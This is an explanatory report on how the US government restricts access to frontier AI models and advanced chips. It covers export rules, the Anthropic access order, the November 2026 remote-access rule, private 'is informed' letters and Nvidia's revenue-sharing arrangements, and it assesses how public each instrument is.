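# Legal instruments for restricting access to frontier AI, and how public they are

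## What it means to restrict access to frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a bank's software can also find the flaw for someone who wants to break in. Partly for this reason, governments have started to control who may obtain or use frontier models and who may buy the chips they run on.

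In the United States, most of these controls rest on export law. That law traditionally covers weapons, nuclear materials, and civilian goods and technology with military uses, known as "dual-use" items (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Applying it to a model that customers use over the internet is new. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), dates the first case to 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its Claude models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

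### Five places to cut access

Developers train a frontier model on thousands of advanced chips, which produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell remote access, which means use of a model (or a chip) over a network without receiving the weights or the hardware. A customer types a prompt into an app, or has a program send it through an application programming interface (API), and gets an answer.

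A Canadian citizen who develops software in Toronto may want access to a model that runs in a data centre in Virginia. A government can restrict that access through rules on chips, rented computing, model weights, use of the running model, or foreign staff, and what crosses the border is different in each case.

A foreign buyer might import advanced chips and run models in her own country. Those chips have to cross a border, where customs officers can inspect the shipment. Chip controls take effect slowly, because refusing a shipment limits how much computing power a country will have next year but doesn't affect a model that is already running.

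She could also rent chips that stay in Virginia, sending her program and data there and getting the results back. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use technology, advised a company that selling computing capacity like this is a service outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider did not need to ask the customer's nationality. BIS narrowed that position in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Advanced chips now need a licence if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will rent out large volumes of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

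If a model's owner sent the weights to someone abroad, the whole model would cross the border in one transfer. The recipient could run, alter and copy it, and the owner could not take it back or shut it off. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of the required standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in one of a listed group of countries. Giving someone the key, knowing that it will open the file, requires the same permission as giving them the contents.

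Most people use a frontier model through an account and never hold a copy of it. When a developer in Toronto sends a prompt, the model runs in Virginia and only its answer is sent back. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered customers abroad who used programs on an American server without downloading them, and concluded that no software left the country, though technology might. Lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning holds for a frontier model. Access can be cut off quickly. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and had withdrawn both models within hours.

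A government can close one of these points and leave another open. Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), a podcast episode from the week after the order, includes the complaint that Canadians had lost access to the American models while loopholes still allowed the chips to go to China.

Suppose the developer moves to Virginia on a work visa and joins the company that built the model. If a colleague shows her the source code, US law can treat that as an export to Canada, even though the code never leaves the United States. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would affect foreign employees like her, since ordinary users never receive weights, and might lock out some of the researchers the company needs to fix the fault that worried the government. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

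### Exports, reexports and licences

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the statute's *Definitions* section, an "export" includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS calls a deemed export.

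A release can happen when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or through a spoken or written exchange. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's staff, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. BIS's definition of a deemed export covers technology and human-readable source code, but not object code, the version of a program that a computer executes. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons for this purpose, so the rule would stop applying to the Toronto developer if she got a green card. If she had been born in Iran and later become a Canadian citizen, BIS would treat a release to her as an export to Canada, because it goes by her most recent citizenship. The State Department's separate rules for arms are stricter and count every country whose citizenship she has ever held.

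A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, as when the developer, back in Toronto, sells her American chips to a buyer in London. If she shows controlled source code to a French colleague in Toronto, BIS may treat that as a deemed reexport to France. Passing the chips to a new user within Canada is an in-country transfer. The US can regulate all three because its jurisdiction stays with an American item wherever it goes. That jurisdiction also covers some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or were made using American technology.

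A licence is the government's permission to export, reexport or transfer an item. An item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needs a licence only where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has imposed that requirement, whether for a type of item, a destination, a recipient or a use. If BIS also has a policy of refusing applications, the requirement is in effect a ban.

### From statute to telephone call

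The power to demand a licence, or to press a company without one, can rest on documents of very different standing.

Congress passes statutes such as ECRA, and only Congress can amend or repeal them. Agencies issue regulations under powers Congress has delegated to them, and publish them in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Only the official edition gives the public and the courts legal notice of a rule, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) one-year suspension of part of its own controls. Agencies often publish a draft and take comments before a regulation becomes binding. An interim final rule takes effect before the comment period ends. The rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

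An executive order can direct how federal agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot give them powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution provides. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to their strongest models. President Trump included a clause stating that the section on this framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, and another stating that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

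Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies it that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement applies immediately, with no comment period. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply with the June letter. A private letter can therefore bind its recipient as firmly as a regulation does, and more firmly than a public executive order, which may not bind any company.

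Developers can refuse a request without legal penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they "are asked" to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other organisations receive it. Refusal can still have consequences. An administration official told Axios that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause its release and sent the June letter when that failed. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the processes around the voluntary framework could create an expectation of compliance, and the Anthropic episode gives developers reason to take that warning seriously.

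In an informal instruction, an official tells a company what the government wants, by telephone or in a meeting, without citing any legal power. There may be no document, which leaves the company with little to show a court and the public with nothing to read. Unrecorded conversations also shape the formal instruments. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how a few last-minute calls derailed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026, after the White House had already invited company leaders to the signing.

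### Containment and sovereignty

States use these instruments for different ends. Containment policy keeps certain countries, companies or people from obtaining or using a capability, for example by stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips. Sovereignty-oriented policy secures a state's own access and control, so that no other state can cut it off. Canada would be pursuing this kind of policy if it built data centres and trained its own models in them. The Toronto developer could then keep working through an order like the one of 12 June, but she would have less protection against a cut in the supply of chips unless Canada made those too.

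One state may pursue both policies, mainly because few states lead at every stage of the supply chain. The United States is home to the leading chip designers and many of the leading models but depends heavily on factories in Taiwan to make the chips. It can deny chips to a rival and subsidise factories at home in the same year without contradiction. A single sentence in Executive Order 14409 makes it policy both to protect American ingenuity from theft by adversaries and to cultivate the country's own advanced AI capabilities.

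Containment is harder to reconcile with selling abroad. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials committed to promoting American technology worldwide while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. But foreign customers who have seen one cut-off have reason to plan for another, so one state's containment can give other states an argument for sovereignty-oriented policy. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of the two models had created uncertainty among allies and stunted their cyber capabilities.

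### How much of a restriction the public can see

A restriction can be open in one respect and closed in another. An outsider may know that an order exists without knowing what it requires, or may have read every word without learning what prompted it. Six points of disclosure keep these apart:

- Whether the restriction's existence is public. Anthropic announced the June order itself; the government had not disclosed it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.
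- Whether its text is public. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, four days after Anthropic received it.
- Whether its legal authority is public. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, members of Congress gave press accounts and conversations with experts as their source for the provisions behind the order.
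- Whether the criteria are public. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified process to set the capability threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
- Whether the factual grounds are public. The June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
- Whether the list of exempted parties is public. On 26 June Commerce allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and identified them in an annex to a letter, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. A reader needs the annex to know who they are.

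Information about a restriction may be unavailable to the public because it is classified, because a statute makes it confidential, or because nobody has published it. An authorised official classifies information after determining that its release would damage national security. People without clearance may not see it, and an insider who leaks it risks prosecution. The benchmarking process under Executive Order 14409 is classified, although agencies may share their assessments with developers where appropriate.

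A statute can make information confidential without anyone having to find that its release would be dangerous. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications and its decisions on them unless the Secretary finds that release would serve the national interest. This protects companies' trade secrets as well as government secrets. The restriction applies to the department, and applicants are generally free to discuss their own licences.

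Other documents are unpublished only because the agency has not released them, and no law forbids their release. The recipient may describe such a document, a newspaper may print it, and anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency can try to claim an exemption. A letter marked "confidential" is not necessarily classified. Anthropic described the June letter within hours of receiving it, and Bloomberg printed it within days. If the letter had been classified, whoever passed it on could have faced prosecution.

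## Published export rules for chips, model weights and remote computing

Anyone can use the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to check whether a company needs permission to ship advanced chips to Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the regulations, which include definitions, exceptions and the policy it will apply to each kind of license application. The text is long and full of cross-references, but a reader can work through it in order.

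### From item to licence

An exporter first classifies the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a coded list of controlled goods, software and technology. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Encryption can put a server in another entry, such as 5A002, so BIS has added ".z" paragraphs to those entries to cover equipment that contains an advanced chip. This can confuse even specialists. After BIS issued guidance on advanced chips in May 2026, someone asked whether it also covered ".z" equipment, and BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that it did.

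A chip's place on the list depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800.

The exporter then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for chips is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In a list-based control, the item's entry and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

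End-user and end-use controls can require a licence because of who will receive an item or what they will do with it, even where the list does not require one. Advanced chips need a licence if the recipient is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it takes delivery, so a Beijing company cannot avoid the requirement by having the chips sent to a subsidiary in Dublin. End-use controls usually depend on what the exporter knows. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid these controls by choosing not to ask.

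An exporter who needs a licence may still qualify for an exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. Otherwise the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS judges the application under a stated review policy. That policy can be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or case-by-case review, which presumes neither outcome.

The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review under published conditions. Exporters still needed a licence but had more reason to apply for one.

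### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious of these export rules was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It extended licensing requirements for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have placed almost no limits on eighteen allies, including Canada, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. For most other countries, BIS would have presumed approval until a country's purchases reached a cap, according to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer*. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau would have faced a presumption of denial. Companies from the allied countries could have received authorisation to build above the caps elsewhere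 only if they kept 75 percent of their AI computing power in allied territory.

The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. A new entry on the list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights are not public) trained with 10^26 or more operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold. Nobody could send such weights to an embargoed country. Only companies headquartered in the allied countries could store them outside those countries, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

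Jenner & Block describes the threshold as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate before release whether a model exceeds it. But a developer who finds a more efficient way to train could build an equally capable model below the threshold, and BIS exempted open-weight models regardless of capability. The entry also did not cover ordinary use of a model, which involves no transfer of weights.

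BIS never enforced the rule. It formally took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance generally due from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May, under President Trump, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and announced that it would rescind it and would not enforce it in the meantime. Jenner & Block reported that a formal notice of rescission would follow shortly, but in late August 2026 CustomsMobile, a website with an unofficial copy of the regulations, still showed the limit on how much computing power companies could place outside allied territory. BIS formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026, but Morrison Foerster note that it kept a few parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing.

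During those eighteen months the official text was a poor guide to what BIS required, because BIS had changed its policy by announcement without amending the text. The text contained licence requirements that BIS had promised not to apply, alongside older ones that it still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to explain that its non-enforcement policy did not extend to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, because the licence requirement for them was older than the Diffusion Rule. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of their customers.

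Entry 4E091, which covered model weights, was still in the text of the Commerce Control List when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter in June 2026. Since November the list has had no entry specifically for model weights, so a restriction on them needs another basis, such as an "is informed" letter.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) removed the Diffusion Rule and introduced new controls. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following Executive Order 14434.

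Its main purpose is to narrow a gap between the rules for buying chips and those for renting them. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could not receive advanced chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from somebody else's data centre. Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, "wherever located", that will supply a significant volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case.

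"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, added up across chips. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the thousands that developers use to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster note that an operator must also add together "linked data centres", which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. BIS often waives its jurisdiction over foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content, but it grants no such waiver here.

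BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, saying they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent any amount of computing abroad to rank its products.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States, as long as the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Commerce also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import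 restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

The remaining change concerns chip factories, which may have to rely on the designer for information about a chip's performance and purpose when they make it to someone else's design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore created a presumption that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest part of 3A090 and are meant for data centres, unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. In an April notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) listed the three ways to rebut the presumption: through an approved chip designer, an approved packaging company, or an "authorized" designer that meets set criteria. The November rule leaves fewer of these routes for designers based in places where advanced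 chips need a licence, so factories and packagers will have to treat more of those designers' chips as controlled.

### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor orders 2,000 H100s. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to a software company in Singapore whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen.

The chips are listed under 3A090, and Malaysia is one of the five countries, so the supplier needs a licence whether or not the data centre has a Chinese customer. If an American cloud company owned the data centre, the supplier could use the exclusion and file reports instead.

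The Singapore customer triggers the end-use control because its ultimate parent is in China and 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is over the threshold. American ownership of the data centre would not change this, since the exclusion for US companies applies only to the five-country requirement. Nor would the customer being a Singapore company with a Singapore address, because BIS expects suppliers and data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership. Data centres already had to do some of this work. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (February 2026) described them as being on the front lines of national security law.

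If the customer rented only 700 chips, the total would be about 11 million and the end-use control would not apply. But if it rented 400 in Johor and another 400 in a linked data centre in Jakarta, the total would again exceed the threshold. The control would not apply if the customer used the chips only to recommend products to shoppers. In each case the supplier would still need the licence for Malaysia.

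The data centre might instead open with only Malaysian customers and sign the Singapore company a year later, when the chips are already in Johor. The operator itself would then need a licence before supplying that much computing, because the regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if nothing is shipped.

An operator that was already serving such a customer when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Lawyers disagree with BIS about how the law treated such arrangements before the rule. The law firm Wiley takes the view in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that export controls had not barred data centres from offering this kind of remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status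 of earlier deployments significant but contestable.

### Control over chips, not over their use

In all these variations, the government controls either the supply of chips to the data centre or a change in how the data centre uses them. It does not treat the customer's login as an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS's 2009 position on rented computing still applies, though more narrowly.

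A Chinese company that rents chips in a Virginia data centre seems to fall outside the new control, because selling chips to that data centre is not an export and the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers". Other restrictions might still apply to the company. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access itself.

Controlling the chips makes enforcement easier because BIS can refuse a licence before the equipment arrives and threaten an operator's future supply. Monitoring what thousands of customers do on machines in other countries would be much harder. But the rule is blunt, since a refusal can leave the data centre's Malaysian customers without chips too.

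### Who wrote the rule

The rule's heading names the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the responsible agency, and both officials listed for questions work there. But in its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

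The release does not explain the arrangement. Exporters must comply regardless of who drafted the rule, because Commerce issued it under its own powers. Although BIS says it did not draft the rule, it is the only office a company can ask how the drafters arrived at 12 million.

### How much the public can see

The rule does far better than the June letter on the six points of disclosure. Its existence, text and legal authority are all public. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to issue all 132 pages without prior notice and comment. Publication also lets readers correct mistakes in accounts of the rule. Johnson describes the data centre control as applying to facilities in arms-embargoed countries, but the text shows that it depends on where the customer is headquartered.

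The criteria are mostly public. An operator can calculate whether it is over the threshold and can dispute the threshold with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) during the comment period. BIS will post the comments online, except for business information that a commenter has marked as confidential and given reasons for withholding. The standard for choosing countries is much vaguer. BIS describes the risk of diversion in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another, and Vietnam could not work out from either phrase how to stay off the list. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Some of the practical detail is on a web page, where BIS warns that the reporting instructions for the US-company exclusion may change.

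BIS gives its factual grounds in general terms. It explains that rented computing could help train or run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This gives a reason for the rule but doesn't show how much computing Chinese companies have rented or what they did with it. In the rule's summary, BIS likewise asserts a risk of diversion in the five countries without describing the cases behind it.

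The public can read which categories of parties are exempt but not which companies hold licences, because ECRA makes licensing decisions confidential by default. Because BIS reviews applications case by case, those decisions will determine how strict the rule is in practice. Under the published text, BIS could approve nearly every application, which would let Chinese companies go on renting much as before, or refuse nearly all of them, which would amount to a ban.

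## Private licence letters and negotiated chip sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement privately, through an "is informed" letter to a single company, as well as through published rules. BIS did this to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, in 2022 and 2025. After the 2025 letter, the government negotiated a share of the revenue from the sales it had stopped.

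### The power to inform

The "is informed" letter gets its name from the wording of Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sets end-use and end-user controls. In the presentation *EAR Part 744*, BIS staff Tongele, Johnson and colleagues call these "catch-all" controls. They apply if the exporter knows of a prohibited use or user, or if BIS informs the exporter of one.

For AI chips, the most relevant clause is in section 744.23 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. The version in force in April 2025 let BIS require a licence for a specific export to "a certain end-user" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item would end up in one of several listed uses, including supercomputers in China and Chinese factories that make advanced chips.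 The clause does not require BIS to find that the buyer has done anything wrong or to share its evidence with the exporter.

Adding a party to the Entity List, BIS's public list of restricted foreign parties, requires more than issuing an "is informed" notice. A committee drawn from several departments must have reasonable cause, "based on specific and articulable facts", to believe that the party threatens US security or foreign policy interests. A single official, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, can issue an "is informed" notice or direct someone else to do so.

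That official can impose a binding requirement orally, even by telephone, but must follow up with a signed letter within two working days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) clarified that a company cannot proceed with a shipment that is already in transit when the notice arrives.

*Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), sets out the same power in nearly the same words. BIS has also adopted this power outside export control. Under the eCFR's *"Is-informed" notices*, BIS can privately tell a carmaker or an importer of vehicle communications hardware that a transaction needs authorisation.

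### Penalties, licences and appeals

A company that ships without the required licence violates the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The civil penalty can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a company selling billions of dollars' worth of chips, the relevant limit is twice the transaction value. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

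The company can apply for a licence in the ordinary way. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally has 90 days from when it enters a complete application in its electronic system to decide or refer the case to the president. Under section 744.23, it considers the level of the technology, the customers, the exporter's compliance plans and whether a contract already exists. The 2025 text set a presumption of denial for most buyers headquartered in China.

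A company can also appeal under Part 756 of the regulations, usually within 45 days. The appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, so the agency reviews its own decision. Filing an appeal does not by itself suspend the requirement.

Large companies can get relief faster by talking to the government. In 2022 Nvidia obtained partial relief one day after it disclosed its first notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). A small exporter with the same problem could not count on such a quick answer. The government let Nvidia keep exporting what it needed to finish developing the H100 chip, support American customers of the older A100 until March 2023, and fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

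### Why BIS writes letters

A letter can name one product and one set of buyers, while a binding rule has to define the product in terms that work for every exporter, and other departments have to agree to it. This is true even when BIS publishes a rule without taking comments first, as it did in November 2026. A letter also suits cases in which the government has intelligence about a particular buyer, because a public rule could alert the buyer or reveal how the government knew.

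A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar chip can take over the lost sales until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes to it too or publishes a rule. This is one reason letters often come before rules. Just Security describes them as frequent precursors to broader public restrictions, and chip controls have followed this pattern. Nvidia received its first notice on 26 August 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the release of the first general rule on advanced chips to 7 October 2022, six weeks later. In November 2024 BIS wrote to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to stop it from making certain advanced chips for Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it published the presumption that now applies to chip factories generally.

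A letter is also easy to withdraw, which makes it useful in bargaining. In May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce with Beijing, without any general rule having come into force. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) finds that BIS is using such letters more often, and warns that the letters make requirements more prone to sudden reversal.

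### What Nvidia told its investors

The public learned of both Nvidia notices because the company is publicly traded. On 24 August 2022, Nvidia gave investors a sales forecast for the next quarter. Two days later, the government put part of those sales in doubt. A listed company risks being sued if it lets investors rely on a forecast it knows is doubtful, and on 31 August Nvidia made a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

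According to an NVIDIA filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022), the US government had imposed a new licence requirement, "effective immediately, for any future export" to China and Russia of A100 and H100 chips and complete systems containing them. The stated reason, according to finanzen.at (2022), was the risk of diversion to a "military end use" or "military end user". The requirement put about $400 million of NVIDIA's forecast sales at risk.

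Nvidia's filing gave investors enough information to estimate the loss but left out details a lawyer would have wanted. It did not name the agency that had sent the letter, the section of the regulations behind it or any evidence of military use, and Nvidia did not publish the letter itself. A spokesman for Nvidia's rival AMD confirmed that AMD had received a similar notice covering its MI250 chip and said the company expected no material effect on its business. Nvidia might have had no reason to file either if its sales to China had been as small as AMD's.

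The 2025 notice concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the published limits. On 9 April the government told the company that the chip now needed a licence. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing on 15 April. It said the government had cited the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China, and had told it the requirement would last indefinitely. AMD disclosed a similar restriction on its MI308 chip the next day.

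In its results for that quarter, NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips and for commitments to buy more. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of them in the same quarter. An exporter reading the published regulations would have correctly concluded that Nvidia could sell the H20 on 8 April, but could not have learned from them that this had changed by 10 April.

The mention of a supercomputer suggests that BIS relied on section 744.23. If so, BIS read the clause broadly, since the text concerns a specific export to "a certain end-user" and the H20 notice covered every buyer in China. Nvidia did not ask a court to decide whether the clause applies that broadly.

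### Fifteen percent of the H20

About three months later, the government changed its mind and assured Nvidia that H20 shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August 2025 it emerged that, in return, Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the negotiations in a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026. The House released the transcript three days later, and CBS News published it as *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees* (2026). BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang said President Trump first asked for half of the revenue. Huang offered 15 percent and later accepted the president's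 final figure of 25 percent. He told the committees that Nvidia had never before paid the government a fee or a share of revenue, and that it would comply with such a demand if the government adopted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry.

There seem to have been no such procedures for the 15 percent. Nvidia told investors in its quarterly report of August 2025 that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. By then Nvidia had the licences but had not shipped any chips under them.

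One of the critics' two main legal objections to the deal is that ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The government could reply that the companies agreed to share revenue from sales, and that nobody paid to have an application considered. That distinction is weak if BIS would not have granted the licence without the promise to pay.

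The other objection is constitutional. Article I provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government can charge exporters for services it provides to them, but the charge must be related to the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses the harbour. A fixed share of revenue has the same defect. The government would probably argue that Nvidia agreed to pay, whereas a tax is compulsory, but that defence is weaker because the government had stopped the sales first.

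Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, seems to have agreed with the critics that the government's share of H20 sales was illegal. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026) attributes this to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who described Teter's interview with congressional investigators. Meeks is a political opponent of the administration, but his account is consistent with the government's next step, finding a different legal form for the payment.

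### Twenty-five percent of the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. The following month BIS published its move to case-by-case review. One condition was that an independent US laboratory test the chips before export.

That condition affects revenue as well as security. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and could go straight to China, but if they have to stop in the United States for testing, they become imports, which the president can put a tariff on. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which concerns imports that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses. The Intellectualist (2026), also drawing on Meeks, reports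 in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* that the administration devised the tariff after Teter had warned that the earlier payments lacked a legal basis. EconoTimes reports that Meeks called the H200 arrangement a workaround.

The tariff is easier to defend legally than the 15 percent because it rests on a published proclamation and a statute, and the Constitution does not forbid taxes on imports. A challenger could still argue that it is effectively an export tax, since it exempts chips that stay in the country and falls on those passing through on their way to China. Huang may have strengthened that argument when, according to BigGo Finance, he described the 25 percent to the committees as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology. A quarter of a chip's value is a large fee for an inspection, and calling it a licensing fee also exposes the tariff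 to the ECRA objection.

### The licences in late 2026

BIS published general conditions for the H200 but worked out the details in private, with help from the buyers. According to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler sent Teter draft national security conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits into a common position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with several US agencies. This summary may be selective, because the lawmakers behind it are investigating Nvidia. If it is right, Chinese companies were able to comment on draft US security conditions that were not public.

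The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

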